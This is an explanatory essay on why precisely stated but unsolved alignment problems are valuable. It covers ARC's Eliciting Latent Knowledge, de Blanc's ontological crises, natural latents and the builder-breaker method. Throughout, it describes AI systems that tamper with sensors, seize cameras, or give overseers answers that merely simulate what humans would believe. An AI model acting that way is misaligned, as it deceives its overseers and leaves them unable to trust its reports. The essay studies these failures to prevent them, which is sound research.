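# The value of well-posed alignment problems that remain unsolved

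## What makes an alignment problem well posed, with two examples

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people operating them want. Some of the field's best-known work states a piece of that problem precisely without solving it. For example, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. They worked through a series of candidate answers and found a failure in each. A second example, a decade older, is the problem of ontological crises, or what happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes. That problem has no general solution either.

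In most fields credit goes to whoever finds the answer, but people also credit problems that nobody has solved. One reviewer, writing under ARC's announcement of the report, ranked it among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and said in the same review that the problem was still open as far as they knew. Whether an unsolved problem deserves such credit depends partly on how good a problem it is, and unsolved problems differ a great deal in that respect.

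### Three tests

In this report, a problem is well posed if it passes three tests: its statement is precise, informed outsiders with no stake in a proposed solution could agree whether it works, and its assumptions are explicit, so that nobody can claim success by quietly changing them. "Make advanced AI safe" may well be what everyone wants, but it fails all three tests. Mathematicians use the term more narrowly, calling an equation well posed if its solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data.

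Alignment researchers have used a looser standard. In *AI alignment open problem*, a wiki entry last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky reserved the label "open problem" for problems that are "relatively crisply stated, unsolved, and considered important". His definition includes crispness but not a neutral judge or explicit assumptions. Importance is separate from being well posed, since a problem can be clear but not worth solving.

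The easiest way to satisfy a neutral judge is to have a benchmark, a standard set of test items with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. They chose these in explicit contrast to tasks that are hard to supervise, and gave eliciting latent knowledge as one of two examples of such tasks. But a problem can be well posed without a benchmark. Mathematicians settle a conjecture by checking an argument, and ARC wanted its problem, eliciting latent knowledge, to be settled in a similar way.

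### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues illustrate eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a toy case in which an owner wants to protect a diamond. The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that can combine in ways too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its core is the predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate samples of the predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage rates well.

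However, the footage can look good even when the diamond is missing. Some sequence of actions may swap the stone for a fake or interfere with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The human observer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, so training pushes the system towards helping thieves tape photographs to cameras. The owner can install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but not a solution, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat any set of sensors, and because it leaves the owner in a permanent arms race with their own security system.

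Their alternative uses information inside the predictor that the owner lacks. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering. They therefore add a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject any plan that involves tampering without having to understand how the tampering works.

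The hard part is training the reporter. An obvious method is to ask it questions that humans can answer with confidence, correct its mistakes, and hope that honesty carries over to harder questions. Letting a weak AI run the vault provides suitable cases, because any tampering would be crude enough for people to spot. Two quite different reporters would answer every question in this training correctly.

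Christiano and colleagues made the difference exact by supposing that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net may instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The reporter they wanted, the direct translator, computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. It checks the points one by one until it finds the diamond, then outputs the value that covers that location. The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, and computes what a person would conclude from seeing them.

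Let *x* be a situation, *z*(*x*) the predictor's internal state, and *v*(*x*) the part of the situation that people can see. The direct translator computes *T*(*z*(*x*)), and the human simulator computes *H*(*v*(*x*)), where *H* stands for human inference. The training labels are human judgments, so the label for *x* is also *H*(*v*(*x*)), and the human simulator matches every label. The direct translator matches a label whenever *T*(*z*(*x*)) = *H*(*v*(*x*)), which holds in any case that the predictor and the humans both get right. If the training set contains only such cases, the two reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If it also contains a few human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not.

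The possible cases, for the question whether the diamond is in the room, look like this:

| What happens in the vault | Human answer from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind tampering that people notice | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind tampering that nobody can detect | Yes | No | Yes |

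Only the last row separates the reporters, and for that row nobody can supply a correct label.

Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious whether gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a model step by step to reduce its loss) would find the direct translator or the human simulator. ARC holds proposals to a worst-case standard, under which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal, so the possibility of getting the human simulator counted against the method. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under several grades of oversight, still explains its aim in terms of direct translators and human simulators.

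Of the three tests, ELK does quite well on crispness. An appendix to the report states the task in general terms, without the diamond example. Given any model architecture, loss function and training algorithm, the solver must supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run about as fast as the original and do the original job about as well. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. The requirements on computation, speed and performance rule out easy solutions, such as building a weaker AI that people can understand.

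The neutral judge has a harder task because of the word "knows". To defeat a proposal, a critic must describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no formal definition of knowledge. Instead they offered signs of it, for example that the fact has observable effects that humans roughly understand, and that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and helps explain the model's low loss. They argued that a definition could wait because every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knows. This seems right for rejecting proposals, but it helps less with accepting one. Once a proposal survives all the flagrant counterexamples, its judges may well disagree about what the model knew. Christiano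 and colleagues foresaw that disagreement and thought that reaching it would itself be significant progress.

Christiano and colleagues listed many of ELK's assumptions, but a participant in ARC's later contest, reviewing the report under the announcement, recalled that many people were confused about what ELK assumed, including where the predictor came from and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) says that the field had so far lacked a precise formal framework for the problem, and supplies one using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs. In this framework, an answer is truthful if it is the actual value of the variable in question, and honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. The ELK problem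 is then to find a training strategy that produces an agent both capable and honest, including about variables that its developers cannot observe.

That is clearly more precise, but it relies on the assumption that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption sets aside a hard part of the original problem, and asked what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Problems can therefore be more or less well posed, and leaving out part of a problem can make it better posed.

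### Ontological crises

The older problem consists entirely of what Friedl and colleagues left out. An ontology is the set of things and states in terms of which an agent models the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal is defined in one ontology and which then replaces that ontology with a better one. Suppose that the agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is about atoms. The agent now learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal no longer refers to anything in the agent's model, though nothing has shown it to be unattainable, and the agent cannot rank its plans until the goal refers to something again. Formally, the goal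 is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state of the old ontology *O*₀. The agent now believes in *O*₁, and needs a map *φ* from states of *O*₁ to states of *O*₀ so that it can value a new state *s* at *U*(*φ*(*s*)). The problem is to determine what *φ* should be. De Blanc proposed one way of constructing it, tried it on a toy corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent had believed, and described the aim as opening the question rather than settling it.

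### How the two problems are related

When ARC published the report, it called the core difficulty of ELK "closely related to ontology identification", a problem that alignment researchers had discussed for years. Arbital, an explanatory wiki, gives the standard version in its entry *Ontology identification problem*. The task is to write a program, which may use unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the designer may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and therefore what carbon really is. The designer also may not know how the agent's learned model represents the world, and therefore where in that model to look for diamonds.

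De Blanc's crisis arises when an agent doesn't know what the world is made of. Arbital describes this crisis for an agent that can consider only hypotheses about classical atoms. Given evidence for quantum physics, the agent will conclude that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results, and it will try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. We would like the agent to decide instead that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this repair utility rebinding, and according to the entry, nobody had even a candidate formula for it.

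The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) arises when we don't know how the agent represents the world. The owner of the vault knows what a diamond is but can't tell which of the predictor's variables represent it.

Both problems would go away if designers were content with goals about sensor readings, which keep their meaning however the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejected this option because we care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital made the same point with the example of an agent that wants webcam pictures of diamonds and will seize the camera to get them. The SmartVault problem involves the same kind of tampering, which Arbital described years before ARC existed.

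Christiano and colleagues at ARC changed the framing of the problem more than its difficulty. De Blanc's agent revises its ontology as it goes along, whereas they started with a predictor that gradient descent had already produced, a difference they considered mostly one of presentation. They were also less inclined to presume that the predictor's insides would look like a "world model" at all. They treated ontology identification as a special case of ELK, in which the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one. ELK also covers predictors that have learned to run optimisation processes of their own. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

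Limiting the problem to unambiguous questions did more to make it well posed. Discussions of ontology identification tended to run into borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for an agent that values diamond. Arbital compared this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, and observed that any rule for carrying a goal over to a new ontology will settle some questions of value. No neutral third party can judge whether such a rule settles them correctly. Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to a narrow version of ELK, which asks only for good answers to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a stolen diamond is still in the vault. People can agree on that answer even if they would never agree about chimpanzees.

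ARC did not claim to have discovered the problem. It described its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important. It gave substantial credit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor of the institute where de Blanc worked, and named de Blanc's paper as the first write-up that Christiano and colleagues knew of. So any credit ELK deserves must be for the way ARC stated the problem.

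### What can become of an open problem

Somebody may solve a well-posed problem. For ELK, the first step would be a training strategy that appears to work on paper, which people could then test on real systems. Somebody may instead prove that no solution exists under certain assumptions, as Friedl and colleagues did for strategies that rely only on feedback about an agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had said they would also accept a weaker negative result: a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

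A problem can also dissolve if its difficulty rests on a premise that is false in practice. Christiano and colleagues described optimists about ELK who think that training on easy questions may generalise to honest answers on hard ones, and that the mismatch between ontologies may never come up. If they are right, nobody would need a solution to the worst-case problem, even though it would remain unsolved.

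When a problem resists solution, researchers may instead take up a successor problem, which is a narrower or reformulated one. In a later paper, the Alignment Research Center introduced formalising the "presumption of independence" as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. By 2026 the center described its current work as "outperforming random sampling", which means learning more about a neural network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs and counting the results.

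A problem can also stay open, as ELK has in its general form. ARC still refers readers of its website to the 2021 report for its broader agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who was coming back to lead the organisation, gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. These outcomes can overlap. ELK is currently open in general, impossible in one restricted form, and replaced by something else in ARC's daily work, so calling it "unsolved" leaves out much of its status.

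Some people value such problems because they think stating a problem precisely is itself progress, since it turns a vague worry into something others can understand and work on. Others value a stated problem as a test, because it can reveal a flaw in a method, such as failing to rule out the human simulator, before anyone builds it. A stated problem may also attract newcomers and give them something shared to work on, as when ARC's prize for ELK proposals drew 197 entries in early 2022. An unsolved problem may also help researchers and funders choose long-term bets by showing where existing methods could fail. Sceptics reply that a precise statement can mislead by drawing many people towards a worst case that may never arise in real systems, and away from problems that nobody yet knows how to state.

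## The view that stating a problem precisely is progress in itself

Some researchers count a clearly stated question as a result, even if nobody ever answers it. *Open Problems*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, put the idea cautiously: "Defining a problem is the first step toward solving it." Its main example was a book by the mathematician Henri Poincaré that named three unsolved problems of physics. Albert Einstein, then an unknown clerk, read the book and solved all three in 1905. One of them asked why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein's answer did not require an ether, so a question can evidently help even when it assumes something false.

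In that story, however, Poincaré's questions deserve credit because of Einstein's later work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has defended the stronger claim that the understanding needed to pose a question is valuable even before anyone answers it.

### Deconfusion

MIRI calls this kind of understanding "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he was no cleverer than they had been, but he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed, and these resolved the puzzles.

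Soares thought that much of alignment was still as poorly defined as infinity was in 1700. For instance, nobody worries that a Go program will take over the world, and the intuitive reason is that it reasons about a board and not about reality. Yet ancient humans reasoned about reality without suspecting that physical equations describe the universe. A hunter-gatherer's muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits seem to count as a small model of reality, while a chessboard does not, and Soares could not say why. Until someone can, nobody can properly ask when an AI system begins to reason about reality. "Precisely naming a problem is half the battle," he wrote, and he admitted that MIRI did not yet know how to name the alignment problem. His list of MIRI's conceptual progress accordingly included early statements of problems, such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction), alongside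 finished work such as logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims.

Soares's best historical example only partly supports his view. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell put their content into three lines that anyone with the training could use. This is good evidence that writing things down formally is valuable. But Maxwell's equations are a theory that an engineer can use to calculate what a coil will do, and an open problem doesn't allow such calculations. Soares also conceded that outsiders had little evidence that MIRI's results had made anyone less confused. For the time being, the case rested mostly on abstract argument, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding allowed people to do. Researchers could feel less confused than they were. Naming problems also did not make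 MIRI's leaders confident of solving them. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, both Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before working on technical alignment.

### The argument from chess

An older argument of MIRI's fits the claim better. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe correctly concluded that somebody was hiding inside, partly because he believed no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, thought the essay remarkably sophisticated, but Poe lacked the concept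 he needed to see how a machine could play chess.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a method that would find the best move in any chess position, given enough computing power. The method uses a tree of every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game. The tree is finite because the rules on draws stop games from going on forever. The method marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards. If White is to move, a position takes the value of the best position White can reach from it. If Black is to move, it takes the value of the reachable position that is worst for White. Once the current position has a value, the best move is one that leads to a position with the same value. No computer could carry this out, since the tree is far too big, and Shannon himself called the question of computer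 chess "perhaps of no practical importance". Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, came forty-six years later.

Yet the procedure answered Poe in 1950 without ever being run, because the branches of the tree cover every choice open to the opponent. It also gave "the best move" a meaning that did not depend on any master's opinion. Programmers could now see what their shortcuts approximated, since a practical program stops searching after a few moves and uses an estimate in place of the true value. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone could justify confidence in a chess heuristic before understanding trees and backtracking. For any AI system, they wanted to know precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Only the second question has to wait until the system exists.

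The fundraising essay *MIRI's Approach* turned the lesson into a way of finding problems, which is to ask what you still wouldn't know how to program if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. You would know how to write a program that gets a high score. It could consider every hypothesis about what produces the score, discard those that the evidence refutes, weight the rest by simplicity, and take the actions they predict will score best, all without looking inside any hypothesis. Nobody knows how to program a diamond-making agent like Arbital's on a computer of any size, because the agent must look inside its own model of the world to find the carbon atoms and keep track of them when the model changes.

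The diamond problem therefore needs a new idea, which faster hardware would not provide. That is worth knowing, and it took a precise version of the task to find it out. But the comparison with chess makes unsolved problems look better than they are in one way, because Shannon had a solution, even if a useless one, while MIRI had only discovered that it lacked one. The rules of chess were also settled before Shannon wrote, so his tree could not turn out to describe the wrong game. No such rules define what people want from an AI, so a precisely stated alignment problem could turn out to be the wrong problem.

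Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has often preceded theory, and MIRI observed that researchers were pushing deep neural networks ahead without knowing why they worked so well. They argued that this usual order is too risky where mistakes can kill people. That is a reason to want theoretical understanding early, but it doesn't show that anyone can get it early.

### De Blanc's map between ontologies

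De Blanc's paper of 2011 on ontological crises is small enough to show what happens when somebody turns a worry of this kind into a question. The agent's new goal is *U* ∘ *φ*, the old goal *U* applied after the map *φ* has translated a state of the new ontology *O*₁ back into the old one, *O*₀. Because one new state may resemble several old ones, de Blanc let *φ* give probabilities, so the value of a new state *s* is an average over old states *o*:

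*U*₁(*s*) = Σₒ *φ*(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*)

The next step is to choose *φ*. De Blanc considered only models with finitely many hidden states. In each model, a matrix *T*ˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *x*, and a matrix *A* contains the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. He wanted the choice of *φ* to depend only on this structure, not on the states' labels. If the two models were nearly the same apart from the labels, *φ* should be nearly a relabelling.

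To get this he brought in a second map from the old states to the new ones, which he "fancifully" called *φ*⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. Start from a state in the new ontology, translate it into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. Let *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly *Q* approximates *P*, added up over the columns of the matrices. The chosen pair of maps is the one that minimises

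Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹)

(The formula as printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which leaves matrices of the wrong sizes to multiply. The prose makes the intended version clear. Readers can catch a slip like that only when there is a formula to check.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations in a row. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. A simple search from random starting points got stuck in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

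| New location | Old location under *φ* | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as hoped, but the example is easy because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models. The sensor terms alone are therefore enough to match the new end with the old, and a goal about sensor readings would have worked just as well. By contrast, if a thief removes a diamond and hides the theft with undetectable tampering, the diamond's absence has no sensor reading of its own.

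Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four old locations. The same *φ* gives the new fourth location a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about a half. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "next to the right end" were the same place. In the new corridor they are different, and the original goal doesn't determine which one the agent wanted. The method favors the second reading but gives the first some weight. That is a definite answer, and someone who dislikes it can now identify which part of the criterion produced it.

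De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and noted that it covers only one class of models and that nobody could compute it for large ones. He did not deal with continuous models, or with agents whose sensors or motors change. But he had wanted only to open the subject, and the paper did that. It specified the form of an answer, a map from new states to old, so the remaining disagreement was about how to choose the map. People who had been exchanging intuitions about quantum physics and atoms could instead argue about a term in a sum.

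### What later statements added

Soares and Fallenstein took up the question in 2014, citing de Blanc, and asked how one could find the ontology of a given goal inside a given world-model, and which types of world-model make this possible. The second question raises another option for designers, who might choose a model in which the goal is easy to find instead of translating the goal into whatever model the agent happens to learn.

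*The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, considered a human and an AI with different models of the world instead of one agent that changes its mind. People care about latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as the happiness of strangers. We want the strangers to be happy, and believing that they are isn't enough. But the variable "happiness of strangers" belongs to our model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, for example, it isn't clear what an AI should do for them. Wentworth defined the problem as finding which functions of which variables "(if any)" in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

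Much of this is de Blanc's problem with causal diagrams in place of transition matrices, but the "if any" is new. De Blanc's procedure returns the best-fitting map whether or not there is a good one, so it would match ghosts to something even if nothing real corresponds to them. A solution to the pointers problem has to be able to report that nothing does. The statement also brings together failures that look different. An AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds may conclude that they don't mind massacres the news doesn't cover. On Wentworth's account, the AI has optimised people's estimate of a latent variable instead of the variable itself. An AI that tampers with the diamond's camera does the same.

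In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) then proved a theorem about when one agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the latent, also knowing *X*₁ doesn't help you predict *X*₂. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, exactly when hers also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that it can be determined from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

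The proof is short. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Alice's latent, then they share the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. No weaker condition would do. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, because each trivially accounts for the connection between them, so Alice's latent has to be a function of each, as redundancy requires.

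One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any fair-sized portion of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you almost nothing about a portion far away. Temperature is therefore at least approximately a natural latent, which is enough for the theorem to apply. De Blanc's first agent also cared about temperature, before quantum physics replaced its atom-based model of the world. If the new physics makes the same predictions about the separate portions of gas, and explains whatever connects them, then some function of its variables is approximately the temperature. This gives a partial answer to de Blanc's example, fourteen years later.

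This is only partial progress, because the agents know that the function exists but not what it is, and Wentworth and Lorell say that they still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. The agents must also agree in their predictions about the observables, and a predictor much better than its human overseers will disagree with them in some of the cases where they most need its help. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also gives a case in which two agents with almost identical beliefs have very different natural latents, though it shows that latents built by one particular procedure stay close together, within a bound it describes as mediocre.

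The history of one conjecture in this work is perhaps the best evidence for the view. Natural latents come in a strict kind, which each observable determines on its own, and a looser "stochastic" kind, where seeing one observable leaves almost nothing about the latent to learn from the other, though you may never know its exact value. The strict kind is more useful, partly because it is essentially unique, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had shown. The conjecture is that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good. In April 2025 the *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for a proof. Four months later *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented one and closed the bounty. Then a step turned out to be invalid, and the people who had posted the proof could not repair it. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen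 worked on the same conjecture, and in August 2026 *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* gave a new proof. A comment under it identifies a stronger version of the theorem that is false.

Everyone involved knew what they were trying to prove, and those who had announced a proof withdrew their claims. It is hard to imagine anyone withdrawing an answer to "what becomes of a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes?", because nothing would force them to.

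### Precise statements of the wrong thing

The obvious objection is that people can agree on what a precise statement means even if it doesn't capture what worried them. Formalising a problem involves leaving things out, and these may include what made it difficult. Friedl and colleagues' causal-diagram version of ELK, for example, assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. De Blanc's criterion has a similar weakness, since it preserves the structure of the old model as a whole, regardless of which parts the goal was about.

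An attempt to formalise the entire field ran into this trouble in August 2026. A researcher working with an AI model set out to reduce each of alignment's open problems to a proposition that is either true or false, and to write the propositions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One part concerned debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The Lean code defined a small version of the game, with claims built from basic statements using "and", "or" and "not". It proved that the side with the truth wins under best play if the judge is right about the basic statements, and that a single error by the judge can reverse the verdict.

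A commenter who had read the code objected that the result about errors sounded general, but its proof was one trivial example in which the judge is wrong and so the verdict is wrong. The commenter added that a judge who knew all the basic statements could work out the answer without any debaters, and that another theorem appeared to be a few inequalities between whole numbers, with variable names borrowed from debate. Lean had checked all of these proofs, and they were valid. But Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from some definitions, and people have to decide whether a variable named "judge" has much to do with a judge. The hard question about debate is what happens when the judge cannot check everything and the arguments are too tangled to follow, and the small game could not represent that situation.

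The author conceded much of this, agreeing that a judge who can score every basic statement doesn't need a debate, that the first theorem only restates the rules of the game, and that the name of another theorem was misleading. The author still maintained that a single counterexample refutes the unqualified claim that debate certifies truth. This is correct, though it is doubtful that anyone believed the claim in that form. The author also replied that the many assumptions the code introduced as axioms are hypotheses for others to check. One of them states, roughly, that any system with "correction integrity" preserves the process by which people correct it, but all the difficulty is in saying what correction integrity would be.

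To write corrigibility as a true-or-false proposition, the author had to separate the question of whether a system goes on accepting correction from the question of whether anyone has captured the channel through which the correction arrives. That distinction is useful, and it can be stated in English. The commenter did not object to the ambition, and thought that propositions that accurately expressed alignment's open problems could be important.

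So the objection limits the view but does not defeat it. A precise statement counts as a result when it has consequences that its author did not build in. Nobody chose in advance what De Blanc's criterion implies about the third location in the corridor, and people can dispute it. The conditions for a natural latent turned out to pick out temperature, and they led to a conjecture that its own authors could not settle for a year. But readers could learn from the debate theorem only that a judge who makes a mistake may reach the wrong verdict.

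## The view that a stated problem shows when a proposed method fails

A stated problem can also serve as a test. When somebody proposes a method for making an AI honest, researchers can ask what the method would do in ARC's SmartVault. If the method could produce the human simulator as easily as the direct translator, it is flawed, and researchers can show this without building anything or having a solution of their own.

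When Christiano and colleagues posed ELK, they claimed that work on it would be useful even if nobody found a worst-case solution. Knowing where the best training strategies fail would help people decide what to measure and watch for in practice. They also expected the work to be quick, since they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The benefit could be smaller than they claimed if the failures people imagine don't resemble those of real methods, or if ordinary experiments would reveal the same failures anyway.

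### The builder and the breaker

ARC's report proceeds as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in enough detail to show how the predictor works and how people answer questions there.
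3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible, and may ask for more details in the hope that they contradict each other.

Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another case or the builder with another strategy. Neither has to write out every detail, but each should be able to supply more on request, much as a mathematician may leave a proof informal if anyone could fill in the steps.

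Christiano had described the same way of working earlier in 2021, in his essay *My research methodology*, where he plays both parts himself. In one example, the breaker's first counterexample fails. It was aimed at imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the AI's data well. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads its predictions off the simulated computer that stores the data. People who adopted this model could predict the data without knowing which atoms made up a person or a hacked camera. But this scenario was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano then found a possible version, in which the AI reasons roughly about some things but still uses concepts unfamiliar to people, and the original problem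 returned.

Details can make a failure story implausible, but the game has no settled standard for when a story is good enough. Nobody can write down a whole world the way a computer scientist can write down the whole graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. In the discussion under the essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah endorsed searches guided by counterexamples, and asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he considered a story plausible until proven implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar".

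With a bar that low, the breaker should usually win. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survived at only 25–50%. If none did, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he also counted as a victory. Passing such a test is a major achievement, but a method that fails may still be good enough to use, and objections to the worst-case standard start from that possibility.

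### From better data to consistency checks

The first strategy in the ELK report, training on easy questions, failed because the human simulator answers them correctly too. Christiano and colleagues next looked for better data by imagining one person operating the vault and trying to fool an observer, with the operator supplying the labels. A reporter that simulated the observer would get some answers wrong, because the operator might exploit a software fault that the observer hadn't thought of. The breaker's counterexample was a reporter that draws the best conclusions it can from everything people understand. It would detect any trick that a human operator could think of, but miss one that relied on physics unknown to people.

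The builder then gave the operator AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker pointed out that gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge with less computation than anyone needs to explain them, so a predictor trained with the same amount of computation could still know more than the people and their assistants. Some bad reporter would fit any labels people managed to produce. Christiano and colleagues concluded that training would have to favour the direct translator for some reason other than its answers.

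They therefore considered adding a penalty, called a regulariser, to the loss:

total loss = *L*(answers) + *R*(reporter)

If both reporters give the same answers in training, *L* is the same for both, and training favours the one with the smaller penalty *R*. The builder has to find a penalty that is smaller for the direct translator in every case the breaker can describe.

A penalty on the reporter's complexity may fail when the predictor is large. The penalty looks promising because the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people see the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. But the simulator's complexity is a constant *c*, because it depends only on the human model, while the translator's complexity *t*(*n*) may grow with the size *n* of the predictor, without any obvious limit. If it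 does, the breaker can make the predictor big enough that *t*(*n*) exceeds *c*, and the penalty then favours the wrong reporter. A penalty on the reporter's computing time has a similar but less decisive weakness, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues left that idea open for further work.

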